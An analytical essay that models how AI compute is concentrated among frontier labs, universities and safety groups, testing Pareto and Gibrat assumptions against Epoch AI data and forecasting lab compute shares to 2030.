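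Clauset and colleagues applied their method to 24 datasets that other researchers had thought might follow a power law, from earthquakes to surnames. The Pareto tail was plausible in 17 of them, but they could rule out the lognormal in only one, the sizes of files sent over the web, where the Pareto tail also failed. They found convincing evidence for a power law only in the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*.

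American cities were among the ambiguous cases. The 580 cities with more than about 52,000 people had an α of 1.37, but a lognormal fitted them as well as a power law did. Gabaix's exponent for metropolitan areas was close to 1. The gap is too large to be chance, and is probably because a metropolitan area combines a city with its suburbs. The same problem would affect AI companies, because one could count either Google or Google DeepMind, which differ greatly in size.

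For the five frontier labs at the end of 2025, with the smallest as the cutoff, α is 1.28 and its standard error is 0.64. An exact calculation gives a 90 per cent interval from 0.4 to 2.5. If α were 2.5, the top 1 per cent of a large population would hold 6 per cent of the total, while below 1 the mean would be infinite. The five labs also cover too narrow a range for any bend to show, because the largest has less than three times as much compute as the smallest.

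### What studies of ordinary firms found

Fujiwara, Di Guilmi and colleagues used a database of about 260,000 European firms from 1992 to 2001 in *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?*. They kept only firms above a size threshold, where the lists were complete. The exponent was 0.89 for the assets of 8,313 French firms, 0.90 for the sales of 15,776 French firms and 1.00 for the number of employees at 15,055 British firms. It also stayed close to 1 from year to year in Italy and Spain. The published error margins are narrower than α/√n implies, but the margins from that formula are still only about ±0.02.

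One test of Gibrat's law sorted firms into five size classes, each about 2.5 times as large as the one below, and plotted the distribution of one-year growth in each. The five curves nearly coincided, so both average growth and its spread were about the same for firms that differed a hundredfold in size. The comparison was by eye and covered only firms that survived and stayed above the threshold.

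Fujiwara and colleagues also proved that a Pareto tail and Gibrat's law imply each other if, for any two sizes, as many firms move from the first to the second as move back. Their data met this condition. AI labs don't meet it in absolute terms, because all five grew at least threefold in 2025, so the proof could apply only to their sizes relative to the rest of the field.

Gibrat's law fits less well when smaller firms are included. Most of the evidence reviewed by Fujiwara and colleagues suggests that surviving small firms grow faster than large ones, though some studies found the opposite. The evidence is clearer that growth rates vary less among large firms. The standard deviation of growth rates falls roughly as firm size to the power −β, where β is less than one half.

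*A Generalized Preferential Attachment Model for Business Firms Growth Rates* (Pammolli, Fu and colleagues) explains this by treating a firm as a collection of products, each growing at its own random rate. Good and bad years for different products partly cancel out, so a firm with K products has a growth variance of V/K, where V is a constant. If all products were equally large and independent, β would be one half, as in the model where chips arrive one at a time, and a firm a hundred times as large would vary a tenth as much. With β at 0.2, an illustrative value, it would vary 40 per cent as much. Real firms probably vary more than the calculation with equal products implies because a few products dominate their sales. A lab that depends on one family of models may benefit little from this averaging, however large it is.

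The model also explains why the growth rates of firms roughly follow a Laplace distribution. Compared with a bell curve, more firms hardly change in size and more change enormously. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, the distribution looks like a tent, with a sharp peak and straight sides, while a bell curve is a parabola. Pammolli and colleagues found the tent shape in data on 7,184 pharmaceutical firms and their 189,303 products, American public companies, and the economies of 195 countries. Extreme changes were even more common than in a Laplace distribution, and came mostly from young, small firms with one or a few products.

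Delli Gatti, Di Guilmi and colleagues (2003), in *A new approach to business fluctuations*, connect the tent-shaped distribution of growth rates to the distribution of firm sizes. The logarithm of a Pareto-distributed size follows an exponential distribution, and the difference between two independent exponential variables has a tent-shaped distribution. But a firm's sizes in successive years are far from independent, so this simple version of the argument would greatly overstate how much growth varies.

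The shape of the growth-rate distribution affects how quickly an organisation can overtake others. Suppose annual log growth has a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a bell curve, an organisation has about a two in a million chance of growing tenfold in a year relative to the typical organisation. Under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the chance is about one in 1,350, so in a field with a few hundred organisations it would happen every few years.

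### Did larger labs grow faster?

The standard test of Gibrat's law is the regression

ln(size next year ÷ size now) = a + b × ln(size now) + error

Under Gibrat's law, b is zero and the spread of the errors is the same at every size. If b is −1, differences in size disappear within a year, apart from those due to chance. If b is +1, a lab twice the size of another is four times its size a year later.

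The table applies this to Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The last column is the standard error of log growth implied by the published intervals, assuming the errors in the two years are independent.

| Lab | H100e at end of 2024 | Log growth in 2025 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.39 | 0.51 |
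| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.74 | 0.31 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

The estimate of b is 0.00, the value Gibrat's law predicts, but its standard error is 0.39. With only five labs, the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.25 to 1.25, so the data are compatible both with differences in size vanishing within a year and with a twofold lead becoming fourfold.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the estimated sizes in 2024 as exact. DeepMind's compute grew 7.4-fold in 2025 if its 2024 level was at the bottom of the estimated interval, but only twofold if it was at the top. Using Epoch AI's alternative estimates for OpenAI, which are based on its cloud spending, lowers b to −0.22. Overestimating a lab's size in 2024 also makes its growth look too slow, which lowers the estimate of b.

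The choice of labs adds a similar bias. Epoch AI selected these five because it believed they had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, so the sample leaves out labs that were small in 2024 and grew slowly.

The spread of growth rates is also weak evidence for or against the model. Log growth has a standard deviation of 0.23 across the five labs, less than the typical standard error in the table. The labs could all have grown at the same rate, and errors in the estimates could account for the differences. Growth varied more among the three smaller labs than between the two larger ones, which is consistent with studies of firms, but a contrast at least that strong would occur by chance 28 per cent of the time.

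Telling lasting advantage from luck requires knowing whether labs that grow fast tend to keep growing fast. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity for a third year-end, and two growth rates from one lab are not enough to show this.

### GPUs across research papers

Research papers offer a much larger sample, since Chen and colleagues have usable GPU data for 5,360 of them. The top fifth of papers had 84 to 90 per cent of GPU capability from 2020 to 2023. A Pareto distribution with α between 1.07 and 1.12 would produce shares in that range, but so would a lognormal with s between 1.8 and 2.1.

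The top 1 per cent would hold 60 to 74 per cent of all capability under the Pareto distribution but only 31 to 42 per cent under the lognormal, so their share would distinguish the two.

The number of GPUs per paper is weak evidence of a tail heavier than a lognormal's. In 2025, 36 per cent of papers that gave a count used one or two GPUs, and 12 per cent used nine or more. A lognormal with those proportions has an s of about 0.8, and its top fifth would hold only 48 per cent of the GPUs. Differences between types of GPU make capability more unequal, but they would typically have to multiply or divide a paper's capability by about five to raise the top fifth's share to 84 per cent. An H100 is only about three times as fast as an A100 in the number format the study used, though some older GPUs are far slower.

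This comparison mixes 2025 with earlier years, and a few extraction errors could inflate the top fifth's share. Chen and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could run the full test. They would need to treat each year separately, because typical capability rose so much over the period. They would also need to allow for GPU counts clustering at one, two, four and eight, because servers come with those numbers of GPUs.

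### Training compute across models

For models, the evidence points away from a Pareto tail. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, studied 296 models released between 2017 and 2023, using Epoch AI's database of notable models. They found no standard distribution that clearly fitted the amounts of compute used to train them. But the division of each year's training compute followed a simple rule:

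share used by models of size m or smaller = (m ÷ largest model)^k

Here m is the number of operations used to train a model, and k was between about 0.9 and 1.1. With k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90 per cent of the compute, and those in the next tenfold range use 9 per cent. In 2023 the actual shares were 90 and 8.6 per cent.

This rule implies that the first and second ranges contain about equally many models, because those in the second are about a tenth as large and together use a tenth as much compute. A Pareto tail with α = 1 would have ten times as many models in the second range as in the first.

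The counts from 2020 to 2023 support the rule. Developers released 17 models within a factor of 3.2 of the largest, 36 that were 3.2 to 10 times smaller, and 24 that were 10 to 32 times smaller. With α = 1, each group would be about three times as large as the one before, so the last would have about 170 models instead of 24.

The database leaves out many small models because it includes only those that are widely cited, widely used, expensive or otherwise notable. But by 2023 a model a thirtieth the size of the largest probably cost more than $1 million to train, which is enough to qualify. Missing models are therefore unlikely to explain such a large gap at the top, though they could hide a steeper distribution among much smaller models.

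Combining several years can make the distribution look more like a Pareto tail. By the end of 2023, the database had 54 models above 10²³ operations, 19 above 10²⁴ and 4 above 10²⁵. In a Pareto tail, each tenfold step removes the same fraction of models, so after a fall from 54 to 19 we would expect about seven above 10²⁵. Even with a Pareto tail, there would be a 15 per cent chance of seeing four or fewer, so these totals alone can't rule one out.

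Kumar and Manning use their rule to forecast how many models will pass regulatory thresholds. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, with a 90 per cent interval from 103 to 306. Each year, they expect about 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest. That number stays steady mainly because they assume the division of compute won't change.

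The forecast is most sensitive to the largest model's share of the year's training compute, which was 46 per cent in 2020 and 15 per cent in 2022. In one example, lowering this share from 50 to 5 per cent raises the number of models in each tenfold range from about 5 to 56. The forecast's intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because its settings were chosen using data from the same years.

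None of this measures the sizes of labs, because one lab can release several models a year and chooses how large to make each one. A flat distribution of models is compatible with almost any distribution of compute among their developers.

### Supercomputers and their owners

Data on supercomputers are closer to data on organisations, because Pilz and colleagues searched for each machine's owner. Adding up each owner's machines would give a size for each company, government agency or university. But the dataset leaves out small machines, and therefore owners that have only small machines, and its coverage varies between companies. An owner that started to publish more about its machines would appear to grow.

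The growth rates still count against one version of the model, Gibrat's law, which assumes that organisations of the same size have the same growth prospects. Companies' leading machines grew much faster than public ones, although the public sector had the most powerful machine in 2019. A regression that ignored the type of owner might make it look as if large owners grow more slowly, when the real difference is between companies and governments.

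### Which data would settle more?

Ordinary firms are the only population here with good evidence for both a Pareto tail and growth unrelated to size, and that evidence covers only the larger firms. Research papers have a heavy tail of uncertain shape. Models released in the same year don't follow a Pareto tail near the top. The data on frontier labs don't yet support any claim about shape.

More years of data on the same five labs would help slowly. The standard error of b is roughly

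standard deviation of log growth ÷ (standard deviation of log-size × √n)

The labs' log-sizes had a standard deviation of only 0.34 at the end of 2024. At that spread, reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take almost 190 observations. If adding much smaller developers raised the standard deviation to 2, then 25 organisations would be enough, even if growth varied twice as much. Epoch AI could add the Chinese labs and smaller companies that publish accounts. It would have to choose them by their size at the start of the period and keep following those that shrink or close.

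Universities may be the easiest group in which to test whether growth depends on size. The 146 American research universities in Allen and Taufer's comparison all have figures for spending on computing research. If log size had a standard deviation of 1 and log growth had one of 0.3, the slope of log growth on log size, estimated from a single year of growth, would have a standard error of 0.025. Spending doesn't measure compute directly, but it would show whether better-funded universities grow faster.

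Manifund's database covers more than 800 safety donors, enough to test the shape of the size distribution. Testing growth rates would be harder, because many donors give in some years and not in others, and a logarithmic growth rate is undefined when either year's giving is zero.

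## Where does the assumption of independent proportional shocks fail?

Gibrat's law assumes that each organisation grows by a random percentage that doesn't depend on its size or on what happens to other organisations. This assumption fails for frontier labs because they compete for the same chips and borrow from the same lenders, and for universities and safety groups because committees decide how much money they get. Some of these failures hardly change the predicted concentration, while others would stop it from rising.

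### Shared suppliers and lenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both rent compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, and $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. OpenAI started with Microsoft, then signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

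The two labs may soon share lenders as well. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone see the $35 billion financing of Anthropic's TPUs as the first of many such deals. They want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. Together the two labs had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If Anthropic stopped paying for its chips, the same investors would probably charge OpenAI more.

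To allow for this, the model can split each lab's logarithmic growth into two parts:

ln F = C + e

In a given year, C multiplies every lab's compute by the same factor, so it leaves shares unchanged. Only e, the lab's own luck, makes sizes more unequal. In the earlier example of pure luck, the top tenth of organisations held 76 per cent of the total after sixteen years. The top tenth would have held 55 per cent if half of the yearly variance had been common to all organisations.

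Common shocks don't always affect everyone equally, though. Between the start of 2026 and May, the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent, according to Epoch AI. A university group that rents chips with a fixed budget would get 23 per cent less compute, while Google DeepMind, which runs mostly on Google's own chips, would be barely affected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so a disruption in Taiwan would hurt both countries but raise American labs' share of compute. A model can include this by multiplying C by a different sensitivity for each organisation.

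### When one lab's gain is another's loss

Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own purchases caused much of the rise in rental prices. If so, the growth of these two labs reduced what everyone else could afford.

Shares add up to one, so their changes add up to zero:

Δs₁ + Δs₂ + … + Δsₙ = 0

Taking the covariance of both sides with the first lab's change gives

variance of Δs₁ + covariances of Δs₁ with all the other changes = 0

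The variance is positive, so the covariances must add up to a negative number. The changes therefore can't be independent, because independent changes have covariances of zero. If all n organisations are alike, the correlation between any two is −1/(n − 1). This is a negligible −0.001 for a thousand university groups, but −0.25 for five labs.

The constraint becomes severe once an organisation is large. The table shows what happens to everyone else when one organisation doubles its share.

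| Share before | Share after | Change in everyone else's combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | −1% |
| 10% | 20% | −11% |
| 25% | 50% | −33% |
| 40% | 80% | −67% |
| 50% | 100% | −100% |

An organisation with more than half of the total can't double its share, so its growth can't have the same distribution as a small organisation's.

While the total supply of chips grows quickly, some groups can expand without others losing any. In 2025 the five frontier labs raised their share of all chips sold from 22 to 31 per cent, yet everyone else's compute still grew about 2.7-fold. If supply had been fixed, the labs could have grown only by taking capacity from others. They had 38 per cent of operating compute at the end of that year, and doubling that share would have reduced everyone else's compute by about 60 per cent.

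To repair the model, suppose that each lab bids for its current compute multiplied by its own random factor F, and that suppliers scale all bids equally to match the chips available:

new share of lab 1 = s₁F₁ ÷ (s₁F₁ + s₂F₂ + … + sₙFₙ)

If the shocks are small and independent, with variance σ², then

variance of growth in a lab's share ≈ σ² × (1 − 2s + H)

where s is the lab's share and H is the Herfindahl index. Suppose that one lab has 60 per cent and ten others have 4 per cent each, so that H is 0.376. The leader's share then varies only 42 per cent as much as its bids do, while a small lab's share varies 114 per cent as much as its own bids, because the leader's shocks affect it too.

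Yet this kind of scarcity doesn't change how concentrated compute becomes. Scaling all bids equally leaves the ratio between any two labs' compute the same as under Gibrat's law, so one organisation still eventually ends up with nearly all the compute. Scarcity changes concentration only if suppliers favour some buyers over others. They have reason to favour large ones, as the guarantees for Anthropic's debt show, so scarcity probably increases concentration, but suppliers don't publish how they ration chips.

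### Whole data centres, and one that changed hands

The lognormal distribution comes from compounding many small proportional changes, but labs gain capacity in large blocks. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reconstructs the history of SpaceXAI's first Memphis site from satellite images, permits and company statements. The site had no compute in April 2024 and 100,000 H100e by early September. It had 200,000 by February 2025 and 276,000 by July.

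Capacity can also drop suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that the site's capacity fell to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, after workers removed some of its chillers and before a new substation was connected. By November it was back at 276,000.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site. Epoch AI then estimated the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100e and now estimates it at 276,000. The deal increased Anthropic's compute by 23 per cent of its total at the end of 2025 and reduced SpaceXAI's by 45 per cent. At their 2025 growth rates, Anthropic would have taken about six weeks to add that much capacity and SpaceXAI about six months.

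Anthropic gained the same capacity that SpaceX gave up, so no model with independent shocks could produce this transfer. The transfer wasn't random either. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. The capacity was therefore worth less to SpaceX than to a rival with more customers than it could serve. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now gets more than half of its revenue from renting compute to those two companies.

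If a lab with share s₂ hands a share δ of the total to a lab with share s₁, the Herfindahl index changes by

ΔH = 2δ × (s₁ − s₂ + δ)

Moving compute from one lab to another raises concentration whenever the recipient was already the larger of the two. Colossus 1 was 4.5 per cent of the five frontier labs' total compute, so moving it from SpaceXAI to Anthropic raises the concentration index from 0.22 to 0.23. Even a very large deal made little difference to overall concentration, though it greatly changed SpaceXAI's position. The index of ownership didn't change, because SpaceXAI still owns the chips.

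The agreement has since grown, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. In June, SpaceX described payments of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at both Colossus sites. In October, Anthropic described payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, and up to $120.5 billion in total. From January 2027, either side can give 90 days' notice to end one of the two agreements, and from March either can do the same for the other. SpaceX told regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", so it could change hands again within a few months.

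New buildings are uncertain in a similar way. The five data centres that developers are building for Anthropic through the cloud company Fluidstack range from 168 to 430 megawatts, and the largest accounts for 30 per cent of the total. If each independently had a one-in-five chance of missing its date, Anthropic could expect 80 per cent of the capacity on time, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. If the same capacity were split equally among sixteen data centres, the standard deviation would be 10 points.

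A better model would add jumps to the smooth growth, some for new sites and some for transfers that add a block to one lab and subtract it from another. The same block is a smaller percentage of a large lab than of a small one, which is another reason volatility falls with size. Saichev and colleagues suggest treating mergers and spin-offs the way physicists treat particles that stick together and break apart, but they have only preliminary results.

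Jumps matter most for forecasts a year or two ahead, when a single site can change the labs' ranking. Over decades, many independent jumps would add up to roughly the same bell curve as many small changes, as long as the jumps grew in proportion to the labs.

### Newcomers that start with billions

Simon's model has new organisations start with a single chip, but some new AI labs start with far more. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has collected what several of them have reported about their money and compute:

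- Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever after he left OpenAI, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025. If it spent all of that on compute at $1.95 an hour, it could run about 175,000 H100s for a year.
- Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, announced a partnership with Nvidia in March 2026 to deploy at least one gigawatt of chips. FutureSearch's median forecast is that it will have 0.7 gigawatts by the end of 2028, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2024.
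- Reflection AI agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia GB300 chips through 2029. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, that would rent about 39,000 of them, or roughly 100,000 H100e if a GB300 counts the same as a GB200. OpenAI had about that much at the end of 2023.

In the short run, large newcomers make compute less concentrated among the leading labs. An entrant that takes a share e of the new total changes the index from H to (1 − e)²H + e². Adding a lab with 100,000 H100e to the five frontier labs would lower H from 0.222 to 0.215. An entrant would raise H only if it took more than 36 per cent of the new total.

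In the long run, large starts can have the opposite effect. An organisation's size is its starting size multiplied by its growth since then. If starting sizes have a Pareto tail with exponent α₀, and growth alone would produce a tail with exponent α, the sizes of all organisations end up with the smaller exponent. Large starts therefore increase long-run concentration only if α₀ is below α. Checking this requires a distribution of starting sizes, and three labs are far too few to estimate one, especially when some of their capacity has only been announced.

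The model also needs to be changed for labs inside rich companies. The compute of Meta Superintelligence Labs is its parent's fleet multiplied by the fraction that managers assign to it. Raising that fraction from 50 to 60 per cent would give the lab another 170,000 H100e without buying any chips. But the fraction can't exceed 100 per cent, so reallocation could at most double the lab's compute. After that, apart from anything the lab rented, its compute could grow only as fast as its parent's fleet.

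Four well-known Google researchers founded Discovery Loop in August 2026. Google is an investor in the company and its cloud partner, and will reportedly supply its compute for at least the first year. A modeler could treat the company either as a new lab or as a spin-off that still depends on Google.

### If smaller labs catch up

Size itself may also affect growth. Smaller labs can copy methods and train on larger labs' answers, which helps them attract customers and money. In the regression used earlier to test Gibrat's law, such catching up would make the slope b negative. The variance of log-size would then stop rising and settle at

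σ² ÷ (1 − (1 + b)²)

With σ = 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the long-run share of the top tenth would be:

| b | Long-run share of top 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 100% |
| −0.05 | 63% |
| −0.10 | 45% |
| −0.20 | 33% |

Even a slight tendency for smaller organisations to catch up would therefore prevent extreme concentration. If b is −0.10, an organisation twice the typical size grows only about 7 per cent less in a year than the typical one. A difference that small would be almost impossible to detect among the five frontier labs, for which the standard error of b was 0.39.

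Anthropic's compute has grown faster than OpenAI's, which is consistent with smaller labs catching up, but SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five at the end of 2024 and grew the slowest in 2025. Labs with more revenue can also borrow more easily, which raises b. A positive b would make compute concentrate faster than under Gibrat's law.

Saichev and colleagues show that the largest firms can still follow a Pareto tail if growth rates depend on size among small firms, contrary to Gibrat's law. For example, the extreme tail need not change if small university groups catch up with medium-sized ones, but catching up among the largest labs would change it.

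### Rules that hit one group of labs

Export controls affect Chinese labs together and leave most other labs unaffected. American policy loosened and then tightened in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* describes a January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that controls American exports. Under the rule, BIS no longer presumes it will refuse licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China, and instead reviews applications case by case under strict conditions. Under guidance issued in May, Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also need licences for advanced chips, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

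The November rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent from others. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provided such compute have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

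The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 0.04 per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. A lab can't avoid the rule by spreading its work over several linked sites, because their capacity counts together.

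The threshold makes the shock depend on size as well as nationality. A Chinese start-up that rents 500 H100s abroad from one provider can keep renting them, but no Chinese lab could train a frontier model with so few.

The amount of compute the rule will affect is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and that most of this is either owned by domestic companies or accessed remotely. Epoch AI attributed only about 1 million to Chinese owners. Smuggled chips and differences in method explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that China rents a lot of compute. Ownership figures leave out rented chips, so they won't show the rule's effect.

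The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who say the lab usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai's next flagship model was already late, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, and the rule could delay it into 2027. Chinese labs therefore suffered two shocks at about the same time, both targeting ways they make up for a lack of chips.

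Other labs may benefit from the rule, because data centres in Asia have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent in November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The timing suggests that the rule freed some capacity, though the price could have fallen for other reasons.

The rule may also make ownership more concentrated. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not if the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. An American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor.

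To include such rules, a model can give each group its own yearly shock in addition to the common shock and each lab's own luck. Suppose that a quarter of all labs belong to a group that loses a third of its compute, and that the two groups were previously the same size on average. The loss adds only 0.03 to the variance of log-size, compared with 0.25 from a year of ordinary luck at σ = 0.5. The effect is much larger if a policy holds back the same labs by as much every year. After five years, the gap between the groups would add 0.77, compared with 1.25 from luck.

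### Groups that live on grants

Proportional growth is a poor assumption for most university and safety groups. Funders often fix or cap the size of a grant, so a group that doubles in size doesn't automatically get twice as much from its next one. A $1.5 million award from the American AI Forge programme would increase a $3 million annual budget by 50 per cent, but a $30 million budget by only 5 per cent.

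Many applications also bring in nothing. When the National Science Foundation's success rate fell from 26 to 19 per cent in 2025, the chance that a group submitting three proposals would win no grants rose from 41 to 53 per cent, if the decisions are independent. A model that multiplies last year's grant income by a random factor can't represent this, because a group whose income once fell to zero would stay at zero forever.

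An additive model avoids the problem:

next year's resources = A × this year's resources + new awards

A is the fraction of a group's resources that remains without new money, such as equipment that still works or the unspent part of a long grant. The equation resembles Kesten's process, with awards in place of the baseline income B. But here A can't exceed 1, because resources don't grow by themselves. Kesten's condition E[A^α] = 1 then has no solution, so growth can't create a Pareto tail. Very large groups can exist only if some awards are very large or some groups win many awards.

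Luck in grant applications also has less lasting effect. If many identical groups each submit three proposals a year for equal grants, with a success rate of 19 per cent, the luckiest tenth receive 35 per cent of the money in a single year. Over five years they receive only 20 per cent, because good and bad years average out. With proportional shocks and σ = 0.5, the share of the top tenth would rise from 22 per cent after one year to 43 per cent after five.

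Past success can improve later chances without bringing back unlimited growth. In the Dutch grant competition, narrowly winning a first grant raised the chance of a mid-career grant by 16 percentage points. If every later round had the same gap, the first win would raise the chance of winning the grant after that by only 0.16², or less than 3 percentage points. The advantage would fade over later rounds unless each win also made the next grant larger.

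Safety groups depend more on the decisions of a few funders, so their budgets fit a committee-allocation model better:

group's income = M₁w₁ + M₂w₂ + … + Mₖwₖ

M is a funder's total budget and w is the fraction it gives to the group. A change in M affects all of the funder's grantees at once, and the effect on each one's growth depends on how much of its income comes from that funder, not on its size or luck. If Coefficient Giving had kept every w the same while its safety funding rose from $409 million to about $1 billion, a group with half of its income from Coefficient would have grown by 72 per cent, and one with no Coefficient money wouldn't have grown at all.

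In practice, funders change w as well. Coefficient's award to Resolution, a new organisation, equalled 27 per cent of the increase in Coefficient's yearly commitments, while BlueDot's quick grants averaged about $3,000. The inequality between safety groups therefore comes largely from unequal awards, and a funder could change it within a year or two. In Gibrat's model, such differences would take many years of luck to develop.

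Proportional growth may still be a fair approximation for whole universities. A university with twice as many researchers can submit twice as many proposals, and its total income is steadier because the results partly average out. At a 19 per cent success rate, the standard deviation of the number of grants is 38 per cent of the mean for a university that submits thirty proposals a year, compared with 119 per cent for a group that submits three. Proportional growth could also return among safety groups if funders based the size of each renewal on the group's current budget.

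## How might the shares change by 2030?

A lab's share of the world's AI compute rises only if its own compute grows faster than the world's. If a group of labs multiplies its compute by g each year and the world's compute grows by a factor of G, then after t years

share = starting share × (g ÷ G)^t

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI illustrated how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI could come to use most of the world's compute. The illustration starts with the two labs holding a combined share of 20 per cent, and assumes that their compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's roughly had through 2025, while the world's compute triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 per cent in early 2031.

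The illustration is naive and soon breaks down. It implies that everyone else's compute grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only 1.3-fold in the fifth, and that the two labs would have 112 per cent of the total after six years. If everyone else's compute instead kept growing 2.75-fold a year, the labs would have 62 per cent after five years, rather than 84 per cent.

The result depends even more on how fast the world's compute grows, and Epoch AI has published several figures for this growth. In the table, the starting share is 20 per cent for each figure.

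| World growth per year | Years to double, labs growing 4× | Years to reach 80%, labs growing 4× | Share after five years, labs growing 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 3.6 | 7.2 | 12% |
| 3.0× | 2.4 | 4.8 | 20% |
| 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 | 41% |
| 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 | 50% |

The starting share matters less. The two labs had 18 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, and 24 per cent if they take two. Starting from 24 per cent, they would reach 80 per cent only about a year sooner.

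### Why estimates of world growth differ

The highest figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, which reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, says the method fits a trend to the compute sold each quarter, so the figure measures growth in new sales, not in the stock of chips. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year. If total capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, two labs growing fourfold a year would raise their combined share from 20 to 80 per cent in three and a half years, but if it grew 4.1-fold, their share would fall.

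The period since 2022 also includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year (You, October 2026). There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

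After a surge like the one in 2025, the stock of chips grows faster than sales do for a few years. The stock tripled that year, from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100 equivalents, so chip makers sold about 13 million. If they sold 2.5 times as much in 2026, the stock would reach 53 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. If sales rose 2.5-fold again in 2027, the stock would grow 2.6-fold.

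Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, close to the result of this calculation. The figures of 3, 2.6 and 2.5 are therefore compatible, and the lower two are the better guide to growth up to 2030.

Growth can still change quickly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The third-quarter shipments exceeded all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

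Shares also depend on the unit used to measure compute. The 4.6-fold growth in Li's title refers to the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on chips' memory and the links between them as well as their peak speed. A lab with unusually new chips would have a larger share of this capacity than of H100-equivalents (H100e).

### The AI 2027 forecast, checked against 2025

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected the labs' shares up to the end of 2027. Dean wrote it in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research within three years. The table compares its projections with Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, as shares of all chips sold. The "implied" column shows what each share would be if it grew at a constant rate between Dean's figures for 2024 and 2027.

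| Lab | Dean, end of 2024 | Implied, end of 2025 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Dean, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 8% | 9% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Meta's lab | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 2% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| All five (before rounding) | 21% | 30% | 31% | 65% |

The forecast did well in its first year, partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean expected the leading lab's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year and the world's 2.25-fold, a ratio of 1.5. OpenAI's compute actually grew 4.5-fold in 2025 and the world's threefold, which is also a ratio of 1.5.

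Dean's forecast of world growth combined a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency with 1.65-fold yearly growth in production. Dean expected production to be limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Dean assumed that manufacturers could double their capacity for both each year, but that more complex designs would use up part of the gain. The threefold growth in 2025 shows that these limits were looser than expected, at least for that year.

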